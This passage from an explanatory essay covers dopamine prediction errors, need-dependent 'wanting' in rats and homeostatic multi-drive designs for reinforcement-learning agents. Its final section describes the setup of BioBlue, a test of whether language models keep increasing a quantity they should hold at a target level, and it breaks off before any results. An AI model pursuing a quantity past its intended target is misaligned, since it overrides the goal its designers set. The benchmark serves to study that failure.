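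These experiments show that dopamine bursts can produce learning, but they do not show that the animal learns value. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), rats received artificial bursts while learning about cues. The rats learned which event followed which, but the cues themselves did not become valuable.

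### Errors about actions

Three 2025 studies found dopamine signals that the original theory does not predict. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on one side after low tones and on the other after high tones, and rewarded correct choices with water. At the front of the striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the water.

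This movement signal shrank as the mice learned, even after the experimenters accounted for changes in speed and turning. It grew again when they replaced a familiar tone with white noise, although the mouse made the same movement. Larger or smaller rewards than usual did not significantly change it. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse goes left after a certain tone 60 per cent of the time, and the action taken counts as 1, going left produces an error of 0.4, whether or not water follows.

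When the experimenters triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mouse chose, the mouse gradually came to favor the corresponding side. The stimulation did not bias the choices it accompanied, so the dopamine seems to have strengthened a habit rather than directly caused the choice. The same stimulation at the time of the outcome had no effect.

A system that only strengthens whatever an agent has just done is useless on its own. In simulations, an agent with only action prediction errors never stopped choosing at random. An agent with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and an agent with both learned it faster, because action prediction errors began to consolidate good choices once reward prediction errors had made them frequent. Mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but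 it increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

### Errors about neutral sounds

If no reward ever arrives, every value and every error in the robot example stays at 0. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested whether dopamine follows this rule. They played rats pairs of sounds, A then B and C then D, 12 times each, without food. At first, all four sounds triggered dopamine release. The responses declined with repetition, as they would if dopamine marked novelty, but they declined faster for B and D, which the rats could predict.

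With five new rats, the experimenters reversed the order of the sounds after training. Dopamine responses to B and D returned immediately, now that no other sound predicted them. With six others, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, but over a few seconds rather than immediately. The rats had evidently learned which sound to expect, not merely that some sound was coming. The recording sites in the main group also showed ordinary reward prediction errors when B later came to predict food, so specialised neurons in a separate region cannot explain the result.

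The classic theory could explain the responses to A and C if new sounds have value because they might carry useful information. Costa and colleagues argue that these responses should then have grown with training, as responses to a food cue do, but they did not. Another result does not fully fit either account. After B had come to predict food, control rats looked for food more often during A than during C, so they had inferred what A led to, but their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same.

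### Errors from part of the evidence

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed 40 mice from their first day on a task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Thirty mice reached 70 per cent accuracy, typically after 19 days. Some learned to respond to the pattern on both sides, while others attended to one side only and made the opposite choice whenever they did not see the pattern there, which worked just as well. A mouse's bias in the first days predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

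Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper, outer part of the striatum, matched each mouse's strategy. In a mouse that used only the right-hand pattern, dopamine rose for that pattern and not for the left-hand one, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. Suppose this mouse chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time when the pattern is on the left, and water is worth 1. When the water arrives, an error calculated from everything the mouse knows would be $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. An error calculated only from the patterns it uses would be $1 - 0 = 1$, because it does not use the left-hand pattern to predict water. The dopamine response to water on those trials was large, as the second calculation predicts.

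The two kinds of error also had different effects on learning. Stimulating dopamine after wrong choices changed later choices only for the pattern the mouse used, while giving water after wrong choices shifted its choices on every kind of trial. Liebana and colleagues reproduced the mice's learning paths with a layered neural network that used a single overall error, but they had to give the network separate errors for separate pathways to reproduce the different effects of dopamine and water.

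### The dispute in 2026

Kauê Costa, a challenger of the classic theory who led the study of neutral sounds, also co-wrote the 2026 history. In it, he and Dudhabhate still call the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They say dopamine mostly fits the simple model in tasks that model can solve, and departs from it in richer tasks.

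Theorists have reconciled some conflicting findings with temporal-difference theory. In 2013, experimenters found that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be zero. The theory can produce this ramp if predicted value rises increasingly steeply near the goal. To explain other findings, theorists proposed that several value predictions run in parallel. Dudhabhate and Costa think such changes cannot account for learning without any reward, and they expect researchers either to improve the framework substantially or to abandon it.

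Other theorists would replace temporal-difference errors with a different learning rule. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event, such as a reward, to what preceded it, as The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* explains. Dopamine may also act on behaviour directly, which is closer to wanting than to learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that the burst of dopamine at a cue helps drive the animal's response.

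New evidence also supports the classic account. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, in mice that had learned no task. They treated the activity of these neurons as the value $V$. When $V$ holds steady and no reward comes, the temporal-difference error is $\gamma V - V$, which is slightly negative, whereas a circuit that measured only the rate of change would give zero. Dopamine rose when stimulation began, settled below its baseline while it continued, and dipped when it stopped. They estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second from these responses. When they paired an odour with artificial dopamine release, the odour came to trigger dopamine by itself, but the response was only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water.

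*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, also defends the theory. It argues that dopamine matches temporal-difference errors when those errors are calculated from the animal's beliefs about its situation.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Campbell and colleagues identified a circuit that subtracts one prediction from the next and found the same pattern in three parts of the striatum. Their finding doesn't establish what the predictions are about, since similar circuits could compare predictions of water, sounds or movements. The results with neutral sounds count against the narrower claim that dopamine errors concern only value.

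### One error or several

Engineers can use temporal-difference learning without settling this dispute. Programs that use it with a single number as the error have learned to play backgammon at master level. The animal experiments suggest what other error signals could add.

An action prediction error would let a robot store a well-practised route as a habit, but the robot would then respond slowly when the charger moves. Prediction errors about neutral events would let it learn a map before it needs one. Suppose the robot has often walked from a hallway into a loading bay and found nothing there. Engineers then install a charger in the bay, and the robot finds it after entering by another door. If the robot learns only from reward prediction errors, the bay gains value, but the hallway's value stays at 0 until the robot next walks through it. With a map, the robot can infer at once that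 the hallway leads to power, as the rats did with sound A.

A single prediction error also doesn't indicate what kind of reward produced it. Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that an agent with only one such error signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. For the robot, a reward of 10 for charging and a reward of 10 for cooling its motors produce identical errors, so the value it stores for a corridor does not record which need the corridor served.

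## Making learned value follow current need

A value learned under one need can be wrong under another. If a robot has learned to avoid a cooling bay because its motors were already cool, it has to reverse that judgement when they overheat. In some circumstances, rats can make this kind of reversal immediately.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. After a lever on the opposite wall appeared, the tube delivered sugar water. Nothing followed the third lever. The rats could not change what arrived, so this was *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, rather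 than *instrumental* learning, in which it learns that its own action produces the outcome.

After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change, which rules out a general increase in activity.

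Later that day, the experimenters delivered the salt again. The rats now licked their lips far more and gaped in disgust less than half as much, but tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The lever and the sodium deficiency together raised Fos sharply in the nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. The deficiency alone had a much smaller effect. The sizes of these increases are uncertain because each of the four conditions had only a few rats, and measuring Fos cannot establish whether dopamine caused the change in behaviour.

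The rats' earlier experience may have helped them. They had already learned to approach the sugar lever, which Robinson and Berridge accept could have made it easier for them to treat another lever as attractive. Ordinary feed also contains some salt, so the rats may have tasted it when they were slightly short of sodium.

### Why a single stored value fails

Suppose a blue light marks a bay that cools the warehouse robot's motors by 2 units. The robot first visits when its motors are at their set point. With the squared drive used earlier, cooling them raises the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. Ignoring discounting, the robot learns a value of −4 for the light and stays away. If its motors later become 5 units too hot, the bay would reduce the drive from 25 to 9, a reward of 16. But the stored value is still −4, so the robot avoids the bay, which is the only place where it could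 correct that value.

Showing the robot the light with the cooling switched off does not help. The reward is then 0 and the prediction error is $0 - (-4) = 4$, so repeated exposure raises the value toward 0 but never above it. The robot might stop avoiding the light, but it would have no reason to seek it. The rats, by contrast, sought the lever the first time it appeared, without any salt.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a temporal-difference error depends only on the rewards and situations the agent meets, so it doesn't indicate how to change a stored value when the need changes. They conclude that the lever must have predicted the salty taste itself, as well as how bad it had been. The rat's brain could then evaluate that taste afresh.

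The reward signal itself does follow need once the outcome arrives. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from rats' dopamine neurons while the rats tasted salt. Activity was below baseline when the rats had enough sodium. When they were depleted, it peaked higher than it did for sugar. A temporal-difference learner with this reward signal would eventually learn to approach the lever, but only after tasting the salt again.

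### Actions that wait for a new taste

When rats have to work for an outcome, they often do need to taste it again. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Gerard Dawson in the late 1980s, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without rewards. Sugar water is more useful than dry pellets to a thirsty rat, but the rats favoured the action that had produced it only if they had consumed both while thirsty before the test. In this process, which Dickinson and his colleagues call *incentive learning*, an animal learns how good an outcome is in a particular state by consuming it in that state.

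In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) tested the opposite change, from thirsty to sated. They let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half of them while thirsty and half while sated. All the rats then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. Before the final test, which again offered no reward, half of each group had free access to water.

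| State when first drinking the solution | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% |

Only the rats in the last row pressed reliably less than the others. The rats in the third row were also no longer thirsty, but they had never drunk the solution in that state, and they kept working for it. In a further experiment, each of two actions earned a different solution. When tested while sated, rats cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk while sated, so the new value affected behaviour through their knowledge of what each action produced.

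Re-tasting may not always be necessary. Robert Rescorla questioned the need for it in the 1990s with experiments on foods that rats had come to associate with illness. Thirsty rats also don't need to re-taste sugar water if it is dilute, perhaps because it tastes like the plain water they have drunk all their lives.

### Why the lever changed and the actions did not

One explanation is that the brain learns two kinds of prediction that differ in how far back in time they reach. A general prediction of value can spread back over many steps. Specific predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue, fade if a few seconds or a distraction separate the cue from the outcome. Inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compare these specific predictions with the state of the body, so a prediction of salt makes the cue attractive when sodium is low. In the salt experiment,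 the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In the instrumental experiments, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a food or drink dispenser and push open a flap. On this account, the lever press gained the general value without the specific prediction.

In one experiment by Bernard Balleine, two actions responded differently to a change in hunger, which fits this account. Rats that had learned to work for food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The smell of food near the flap could explain this, but in a 1995 follow-up, re-tasting the food again mattered less for the action closest to it.

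A 1983 salt experiment by Dickinson and a colleague supports the same conclusion. Some rats had to press a lever for salt water and received plain water free, while others had to press for plain water and received salt water free. When the experimenters later made them sodium-deficient, both groups pressed the lever equally often, and they pressed more if they had received more salt water in training. The rats seem to have associated the chamber with salt, which energised whatever they did there without directing them to the action that had produced the salt water.

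Dayan and Berridge discuss another possibility, based on a 2005 theory by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. A rat may have a planning system that works out the new value of the outcome and a habit system that does not. The planning system's estimates are less certain in an unfamiliar state, so the habit system controls behaviour until the rat tastes the outcome, which removes the uncertainty. Predicting an outcome from a cue involves less uncertainty, because the rat doesn't have to judge whether its action will work.

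Two findings that Dayan and Berridge review fit better with separate mechanisms. Drugs that block dopamine leave incentive learning intact but suppress the pull of cues. Rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain usually associated with planning, can still adjust learned behaviour to a new need for salt. Neither finding is conclusive, and Dayan and Berridge leave the question open. Lengthening the gap between the lever and the salt would be a useful test. If the timing account is right, the instant attraction should fade even if the rats still know that the lever signals salt.

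### Wanting without liking

The salt lever attracted the rats, and most of them also licked their lips shortly before it disappeared, as they would at a pleasant taste. Wanting and liking changed together in this experiment. The evidence that they can change independently comes from other work.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' striatum, including the nucleus accumbens. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson who ran the salt experiment.) Rats with such damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and starve unless someone feeds them. When the researchers put liquids directly into the rats' mouths, however, the rats licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine just as healthy rats do, so their liking was normal even though they no longer wanted food. They also learned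 to dislike a sweet taste that preceded illness.

These conclusions depend on treating mouth movements as a measure of pleasure, but studies of people also support them, since people given dopamine-blocking drugs still report pleasure. Roy Wise, who had proposed that dopamine produces pleasure, later withdrew the claim that blocking it reduces pleasure. In a later review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. They explain addiction as wanting that has grown excessive, even when the drug brings little pleasure.

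A standard reinforcement-learning agent uses the same value to predict reward and to choose what to pursue. If a designer lets need strengthen the pull of a cue without changing the stored prediction, the agent can pursue something much more strongly than its prediction justifies.

### Scaling a learned value by need

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a way to compute wanting from a stored value and the present state of the body. They leave the learned values alone and apply a factor $\kappa$ when the animal meets the cue again:

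$$\tilde V(s_t) = \kappa\, r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$\tilde V(s_t)$ is the cue's current pull, $r_t$ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the stored value of what follows. At $\kappa = 1$, the pull equals the learned value. Appetite raises $\kappa$ and satiety lowers it toward 0. Each need has its own $\kappa$, so a shortage of salt does not increase the pull of every cue.

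This formula cannot explain the salt experiment. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues give an unpleasant salt cue a learned value of about −1.3. If the need for salt raises $\kappa$ to 5, the pull becomes −6.5, and the rat should avoid the lever even more. A negative $\kappa$ would reverse the sign, but it would also make the most disgusting concentration of salt the most attractive. For cases in which the sign changes, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term instead of multiplying:

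$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

With $\kappa = 5$ and no later reward, the pull is now $-1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3$. At $\kappa = 2$ it is still −0.6, so only a strong need reverses the rat's behaviour.

In both versions, need changes only the reward attached to the present cue. Suppose two cues in a row lead to a reward of 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Doubling $\kappa$ raises the pull of the second cue from 10 to 20 but leaves the first at 9. Zhang and colleagues tested this pattern in rats by recording from the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Both amphetamine and lasting changes from earlier doses strengthened responses to the cue just before the sugar, but not to the earlier cue or the sugar itself. In a separate experiment, neurons in the same region began to respond as strongly to a tone that predicted salt as to one that predicted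 sugar, before the sodium-deficient rats had tasted any salt.

The model describes the change in behaviour better than it explains it, because researchers must know whether a value will change sign before they can choose between the multiplicative and additive versions. Berridge, who helped devise the model, and Dayan also point out that it requires more information than a single stored value contains. To apply the right $\kappa$, the brain must know which outcome the cue predicts and separate the immediate reward from everything that comes later, which already amounts to having a simple model of the world.

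### Three designs for a robot

The designer of the warehouse robot can make the need part of the input to the value function. The robot then learns one value for the blue light when its motors are cool and another when they are hot. Choosing an action remains fast, but the robot has more to learn, because 100 locations, 10 battery levels and 10 motor temperatures make 10,000 combinations. A neural network can fill in gaps between combinations it has experienced, but its output is a guess when a motor is much hotter than any in training. This design resembles incentive learning, since the robot needs experience of an outcome under each need. Starting training runs from a wide range of internal states helps provide that experience.

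With a world model, a robot can respond to a need the first time it occurs. The robot learns that the bay cools its motors by 2 units, then uses the drive function to calculate what that cooling is worth now. The value is −4 at the set point and 16 when the motors are 5 units too hot. The robot needs no new experience because the designer has specified how every level of heat affects the drive. If that specification is wrong for extreme heat, the robot will make the wrong choice. Planning also takes computation at every decision, and errors in the model accumulate over long routes.

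A version of this design that needs less computation stores the expected change in each internal quantity for every cue. The blue light is then recorded as 2 units of cooling, regardless of how much the robot currently needs cooling. This works well for immediate outcomes but becomes less accurate over a long trip, because the robot's needs will change along the way.

The method that needs the least computation is to store a separate value for each need and scale it by the current strength of that need when the robot decides what to do. This suits outcomes that are useful at some times and useless at others, such as charging. It fails for the cooling bay, because multiplying a stored value of −4 by 5 gives −20, so the robot avoids the bay more strongly just when it needs cooling. Adding a term can reverse the sign, but the designer has to choose its size, and a bay that barely cools the motors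 gets the same boost as one that cools them well. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a model of the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum. The model also lets bodily state alter learned preferences when the animal chooses, and the paper gives salt as an example of an outcome that can change from aversive to attractive.

| Design | Can respond correctly to a need it has never had? | Main cost |
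|---|---|---|
| Need as an input to value | Only if the network generalises well | Experience across many internal states |
| World model and drive function | Yes, if both are accurate | Computation at each decision |
| Stored values scaled by need | Yes for changes in strength; changes of sign need tuning | Separate values and a scaling rule for each need |

### Agents with an internal need signal

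In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues built a simulated agent with levels of nutrition, stamina and restlessness. The reward it received for eating or resting depended on its internal state and on how easily it could find what it needed. Training repeatedly started the agent from random internal states, and it learned which behaviours to perform until its needs were met. Adjusting the reward made learning faster and behaviour more stable. The adjustment applies when an outcome arrives, so it does not by itself change the value of a cue the agent has already learned.

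More recently, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, combined Pavlovian and instrumental learning in a simulated team of agents searching for a hidden target without satellite positioning. A Pavlovian part learns which radio signals precede good or bad outcomes and biases the agent toward or away from places with those signals. One instrumental part learns action values from experience, and another plans with a learned model. The agent gives more weight to whichever instrumental part has recently predicted more reliably. The combined system learned faster than standard methods and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty.

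Another component monitors battery level and mission time. As these move away from their normal range, it subtracts a growing penalty from the reward, which discourages wasteful routes. Shan and colleagues chose to subtract a limited penalty rather than multiply rewards because this keeps the prediction errors stable. A low battery therefore increases the penalty for waste, but a penalty alone cannot make the agent seek a place it has learned to avoid.

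### The test

The salt experiment provides a test for any agent of this kind, which is to change the need and present the old cue without allowing new learning. An engineer would train the warehouse robot to avoid the blue light while its motors are cool, then switch off all updates to its stored values. These include updates from replayed or imagined experience, which some planning agents, such as the one built by Shan and colleagues, make in the background. The engineer would then heat the motors beyond any level in the training records and show the light with the cooling bay turned off. Only the robot's first response would count as evidence of an immediate change.

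The engineer should also show a light that leads to the charger. If the robot approaches both lights more eagerly, heat may simply have made it more active. When the motors cool, the robot should go back to avoiding the blue light.

Moving the light further from the bay helps identify which mechanism the robot uses. A robot that plans with an accurate model should still approach a light ten steps away. A robot that uses the rule of Zhang and colleagues should approach a light beside the bay but not a distant one. A robot that stores one value per cue will avoid both lights, however hot its motors become.

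## Combining several drives

Late in a shift, the warehouse robot may have a low battery, hot motors and a shelf of undelivered parcels. The charger, cooling bay and shelf are in different places, so the robot can go to only one at a time. Researchers often study a minimal version of this conflict, the *two-resource problem*. For example, the simulated agents in *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* have to keep both their energy and their social contact at workable levels.

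Averaging the actions that competing drives would produce seldom helps. Yang describes behaviour-based controllers that either choose one behaviour's action or average the actions of several. If one behaviour would turn the robot left to the charger and another would turn it right to the cooling bay, the average sends it straight ahead, and it reaches neither. Designers have instead combined the drives into one reward, given each drive its own learner, or let the drives influence a higher process that chooses goals.

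### One reward for everything

The simplest reward adds up the deficits and pays the robot for reducing the total. Whether this protects every need depends on how the designer adds them. Using the earlier units, in which a charge deficit of 10 means an empty battery, compare a robot that is 5 units short of charge and 5 units too hot with one that has cool motors and no charge at all:

| Drive function | Deficits (5, 5) | Deficits (10, 0) |
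|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squares | 50 | 100 |
| Square root of summed fourth powers | 35.4 | 100 |

Under the plain sum, the two robots are equally well off, so a robot can neglect one need if it makes up the difference on the other. Suppose a robot has a charge deficit of 4 and a heat deficit of 10, and that a step at the charger restores 2 units of charge while a step at the cooling bay removes 1 unit of heat. Charging lowers the plain sum by 2 and cooling lowers it by 1, so the robot charges while its motors stay dangerously hot. If the deficits are squared before they are added, charging lowers the sum by $16 - 4 = 12$ and cooling lowers it by $100 - 81 = 19$, so the robot cools its motors first.

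Parcel deliveries have no set point. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) distinguishes quantities that an agent should keep at a level, where an excess is harmful, from open-ended objectives, where more is better but each extra unit should count for less. When an agent combines the two kinds, the relative size of their rewards matters. With a squared drive and a charge deficit of $d$, the next unit of charge earns $2d - 1$. If a parcel earns 5, a robot that compares only immediate rewards keeps delivering until its deficit exceeds 3. If a parcel earns 20, it never stops to charge, because even the first unit into an empty battery earns only 19. Looking further ahead helps if a flat battery would prevent later deliveries, but not at the end of a shift.

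### A learner for each drive

A designer can avoid a common reward by training a separate learner for each drive. Each one learns *action values*, its predictions of the return from taking each action in the current state, using only its own reward. The agent adds up these values and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the warehouse has a third bay that charges slowly and cools a little:

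| Action | Charge learner | Heat learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Go to the cooling bay | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Go to the shared bay | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The robot goes to the shared bay, although neither learner ranks it first.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with a single learner. The simulated agent lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner. It saw the nine squares around it and its four internal levels, which started at 0.5 and had set points of 5. At each step, every level fell by 0.004 and rose by the amount of the matching resource on the new square. The agent learned over one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

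The single learner was one neural network, rewarded for reducing an overall drive with the exponents $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total and used a discount factor of 0.5, which had worked best for the single learner.

The modular agent needed much less random exploration. Agents of this kind usually begin by acting at random and gradually rely more on what they have learned. The single learner improved when this period was longer, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single learners with only 1 per cent of its actions random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one drive provides exploration for the others. When the learner for one resource steers the agent into a corner, the other three learn about places they would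 not have steered it to.

The modular agent also handled a fault better. Halfway through the run, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, a value the networks had never received as input. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Some of this advantage may come from the reward formula rather than from the separate learners. A level stuck at 20 is 15 units from its set point, which makes the single learner's drive at least 225. Reducing another deficit from 2 to 1 then earned the single learner only about 0.03, while the modular agent still earned 3. A fairer test would reward the single learner for the reduction in the sum of squared deviations, which equals the four modules' total reward.

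An agent in the grid could also change goals often and lose little, because resources never ran out and walking between opposite corners took about 20 steps and lowered each level by only 0.08. Dulberg and colleagues extended the work to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without prompting and coped with changing surroundings, and they still regulated themselves well as the number of needs grew.

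*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that a single learner's computational burden grows exponentially with the number of quantities it tracks, which makes it difficult to add needs. A third need with 10 levels would increase the robot's earlier 10,000 combinations to 100,000, whereas three learners that each track one need require only 3,000 values in total. This saving depends on each learner ignoring the other needs, but each of the 2022 networks received the levels of all four.

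Separate learners can also overvalue long trips. A standard action-value learner calculates the value of each action as if it will also choose the later ones. The charge learner may therefore place a high value on setting out for a distant charger, even though the heat learner will turn the robot around halfway. The grid experiment barely tested this problem because its discount factor was 0.5, which reduces a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its size.

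### Drives that vote for goals

CLARION, a computer model of the human mind developed by Ron Sun and colleagues, separates drives from goals. Many drives are active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, describes bodily drives, such as food, water, sleep and avoiding danger, and social or mental ones, such as belonging, recognition, fairness and curiosity. An agent can also acquire drives through conditioning or from instructions, so it could acquire a drive to deliver parcels.

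A drive's strength usually depends on both the deficit and what the agent perceives. For food, one version of the formula is

$$ds_{\text{food}} = 0.95 \times \max(0.30 \times \text{deficit},\ \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit})$$

With a deficit of 0.8, the strength is 0.76 when food is in plain view (a stimulus of 1) and 0.23 when no food is in sight. The first term in the brackets keeps a hungry agent searching when it sees no sign of food. Multiplying the deficit by the stimulus makes the drive stronger when food is visible, as incentive theories require.

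A separate process then scores each possible goal by multiplying every drive's strength by how well that goal has served the drive in the past, and adding the results. Like the summed action values, this method can select a shared bay that partly serves two needs. CLARION can instead choose a goal using only the strongest drive, but Wilson and colleagues prefer the summed score. Once the agent has a goal, another module generates reward according to how well the current situation satisfies that goal, so the learner that controls movement only has to work out how to reach it.

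CLARION can store goals in a stack or a list. In a stack, a new goal goes on top of the old one, and the agent returns to the old goal after finishing the new one. For example, a robot could interrupt a delivery to recharge and then resume the delivery. In a list, goals compete, and each one fades unless the agent sets it again. Wilson and colleagues consider the list more realistic because it allows the agent to alternate between goals.

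### A household agent with seven values

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the higher process. (Chunhui Zhang's team is not the group that modelled wanting.) The agent, ValuePlanner, lives in a simulated home with 94 objects and receives no tasks. Its motives come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes ten broad human motivations and how they support or oppose one another. The researchers adapted these to seven: bodily security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment, which means making everyday activities more satisfying. They left out power, tradition and universalism because a home with one occupant offers little scope for them.

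Each simulated personality has a fixed weight for every value. A sequence of actions scores

$$\Delta V = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,\Delta V_i$$

where $\Delta V_i$ is the gain on value $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4.1 proposes a list of goals, such as a clean table or a filled cup, and a second copy of the model criticises the list and requests changes. A conventional planning program then finds the actions that achieve each goal. After each success, the language model reconsiders the remaining goals.

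The researchers tested each of five personalities from two starting bodily states, and GPT-5 scored the results. ValuePlanner averaged 17.1, compared with 11.9 for D2A, an earlier agent driven by simulated desires, and 7.6 for ReAct, which chooses one step at a time. It also used about 16 kinds of action per run, while D2A used 10. However, observers could not infer its priorities more reliably than those of the other agents. Its score for matching the assigned personality was 0.80, within the other agents' range of 0.75 to 0.81.

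Most of the improvement seems to come from revising plans. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored 12.4, close to D2A. All the agents had received the same descriptions of the seven values, so the descriptions do not explain the difference. Reconsidering goals after each success did not raise the score. A version that kept to its original plan scored 18.3, although 5.1 per cent of its actions failed instead of 3.0 per cent. The scores rely on a language model's judgement, but 13 people who compared pairs of runs largely agreed with it.

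The weighted sum has the same weakness as the plain sum of deficits. If achievement has a weight of 0.9 and bodily security 0.1, a gain of 5 from studying counts for 4.5, while a gain of 8 from eating counts for 0.8. Zhang and colleagues give less credit for repeated actions, which discourages endless studying but does not guarantee that the agent will eat. In their test, an "Achiever" who started exhausted did sleep before working. A designer who needs that guarantee could make the weight on bodily security rise steeply with the deficit.

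### Dithering and starvation

An agent that always acts on its strongest drive may keep switching goals. Suppose the robot sets out for the charger with a charge drive of 0.60 and a heat drive of 0.58. Driving raises the heat drive by 0.01 per step, so after three steps the robot turns toward the cooling bay. It stays there only until the heat drive falls below the charge drive, then sets out for the charger again. This *dithering* would appear in a log as frequent goal changes and short visits, with both deficits remaining high.

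CLARION gives the current goal a bonus to prevent this. With a bonus of 0.15 and a steady charge drive, the robot would keep heading for the charger unless its heat drive exceeded 0.75. It should also keep charging after charge stops being its strongest need, or it will soon have to return. But if the bonus is too large, the robot will go on charging while its motors overheat.

Animals have another way to limit such conflicts. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes how hunger makes foraging more attractive and unrelated activities, such as play, less so. When an agent simply adds the values from separate learners, a hunger learner can outweigh a play learner but cannot lower the value it assigns to play. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is closer to the animal case, because a large deficit reduces the reward for relieving smaller ones. These resemblances do not establish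 how the brain combines needs, and Dulberg and colleagues note that it may not convert them into a common currency at all.

Suppression can cause *starvation*, in which an agent neglects one need while serving the others. In animals, eating normally reduces hunger, so other needs can then take priority. A robot might wait indefinitely at a broken charger while its motors overheat. An average can hide the problem, since deficits of 0, 0, 0 and 12 have the same average as four deficits of 3. Dulberg and colleagues' main score, the sum of all deviations, has this limitation, although they also plotted each level separately. Engineers should record the worst deficit for each need and how long it lasted.

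### Runaway pursuit in language models

An agent may also keep increasing a quantity that it should hold at a target level. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for this failure. At each of 100 steps, the model received its internal levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with the amounts it would consume. The levels also rose or fell at random. Consumption earned 1 point per unit, but a level more than 10 units from its target incurred a penalty of 10 points for every unit of deviation. Each model attempted each task ten times.

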